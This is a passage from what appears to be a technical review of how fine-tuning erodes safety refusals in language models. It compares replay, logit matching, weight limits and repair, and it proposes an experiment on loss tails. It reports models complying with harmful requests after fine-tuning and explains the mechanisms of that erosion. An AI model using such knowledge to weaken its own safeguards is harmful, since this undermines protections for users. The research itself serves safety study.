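How closely a model preserved its original refusal direction was a poor predictor of safety. In Mistral, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the original after supervised replay and 0.74 without replay, but harmful compliance was 1.0% with replay and 69.6% without it. After logit matching, the cosine was 0.98, yet the model still complied almost half the time. In Llama, removing the model's current refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after logit matching but only 6% after supervised replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated the refusal direction from the difference between average activations, which need not match the direction that determines whether the model refuses. Supervised replay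 may also have spread refusal over several directions.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, compare replay with limits on how far the weights can move. In their analysis of replay, the later training adds a safety loss with weight λ. The excess loss on the original safety data is then of order 1/λ, plus terms that grow with the difference between the original safety data and the replayed data. The cost to the new task is at most

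λ × (disagreement between the two sets of answers on prompts that appear in both)

If the datasets share no prompts, this bound is zero. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives the ideal answers on both datasets, so it assumes such a model exists. The margin theory similarly requires the two tasks to be jointly separable. But the bound describes only the best solution. During a short training run, different prompts with similar features can interfere strongly, even though they cause no conflict in this theory.

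If later training can move the weights by at most ε, the safety loss rises by at most ε times its steepest slope near the starting weights. This method needs no safety data, but the limit can prevent the model from learning the new task. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, it kept the loss on the original data low but left a larger gap on the new task than replay did. The experiments measured loss and used Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of safety data, so they don't show how either method affects refusals.

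Developers could also wait until refusal has eroded and then repair it, although in the two-example calculation the repaired model gets the later example wrong again. Guo and colleagues found that 50 safety examples were enough for the repair, even after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, although accuracy on one reading test fell by 10.6 points in one fully fine-tuned model. They didn't report how the repaired models performed on the fine-tuning examples, where the margin explanation predicts a drop.

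Such quick recovery suggests that many refusal margins were only slightly negative. Huang and colleagues predict quick recovery for a different reason. In their theory, earlier safety training changes the relative probabilities of acceptable and unacceptable responses in a way that outlasts the visible refusals, so the same data have a stronger effect the second time. They observed faster relearning in experiments on safety and on the sentiment of generated text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing an eroded model with one that never had safety training, on prompts where both have the same refusal margin. If the eroded model still learned to refuse faster, the margin alone would not explain its recovery.

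### Changing only the tail of the loss

The gradient-overlap explanation depends only on the angle between the tasks and the size of the update. In the margin explanation, the tail of the loss also matters because it determines which later examples continue to influence training. To isolate the tail's effect, researchers could fine-tune the same chat model on the same harmless data with two losses that are identical up to a margin of 2. Beyond that point, the slope of one would shrink like e^(−m) and the other like 1/m². If every example starts below a margin of 2, both runs begin with the same gradient and therefore the same overlap with refusal. Researchers would then compare refusal margins after the weights in both runs had moved the same distance.

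They should not also force the final updates to have the same overlap with refusal. In a linear model, an update's length and its angle with a refusal gradient determine how much that refusal margin changes, so if both were fixed, the tail could have no further effect.

The later data would need to include both examples that oppose refusal and examples that support it. Suppose that partway through training, the model has a margin of 3 on the opposing examples and 6 on the supporting ones. There are ten times as many supporting examples, and the two kinds are otherwise equally influential. Under the exponential tail, each opposing example has about 20 times the pull of a supporting one, so refusal erodes. Under the polynomial tail, it has only 4 times the pull, so the supporting examples outweigh the opposing ones and refusal grows stronger.

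Plain SGD would be the best optimizer for this test, because first-order predictions held up longer under SGD than under Adam in Su and Zhang's experiments. Researchers would also need to measure the refusal gradients repeatedly, because a change in the network's features could make the runs diverge for reasons unrelated to margins. If the gradients stayed stable and refusal eroded in only one run, the tail would be responsible. If refusal eroded equally in both runs, even with data chosen to make the tails pull in opposite directions, the max-margin theorem would add nothing to an explanation based on overlap and update size.
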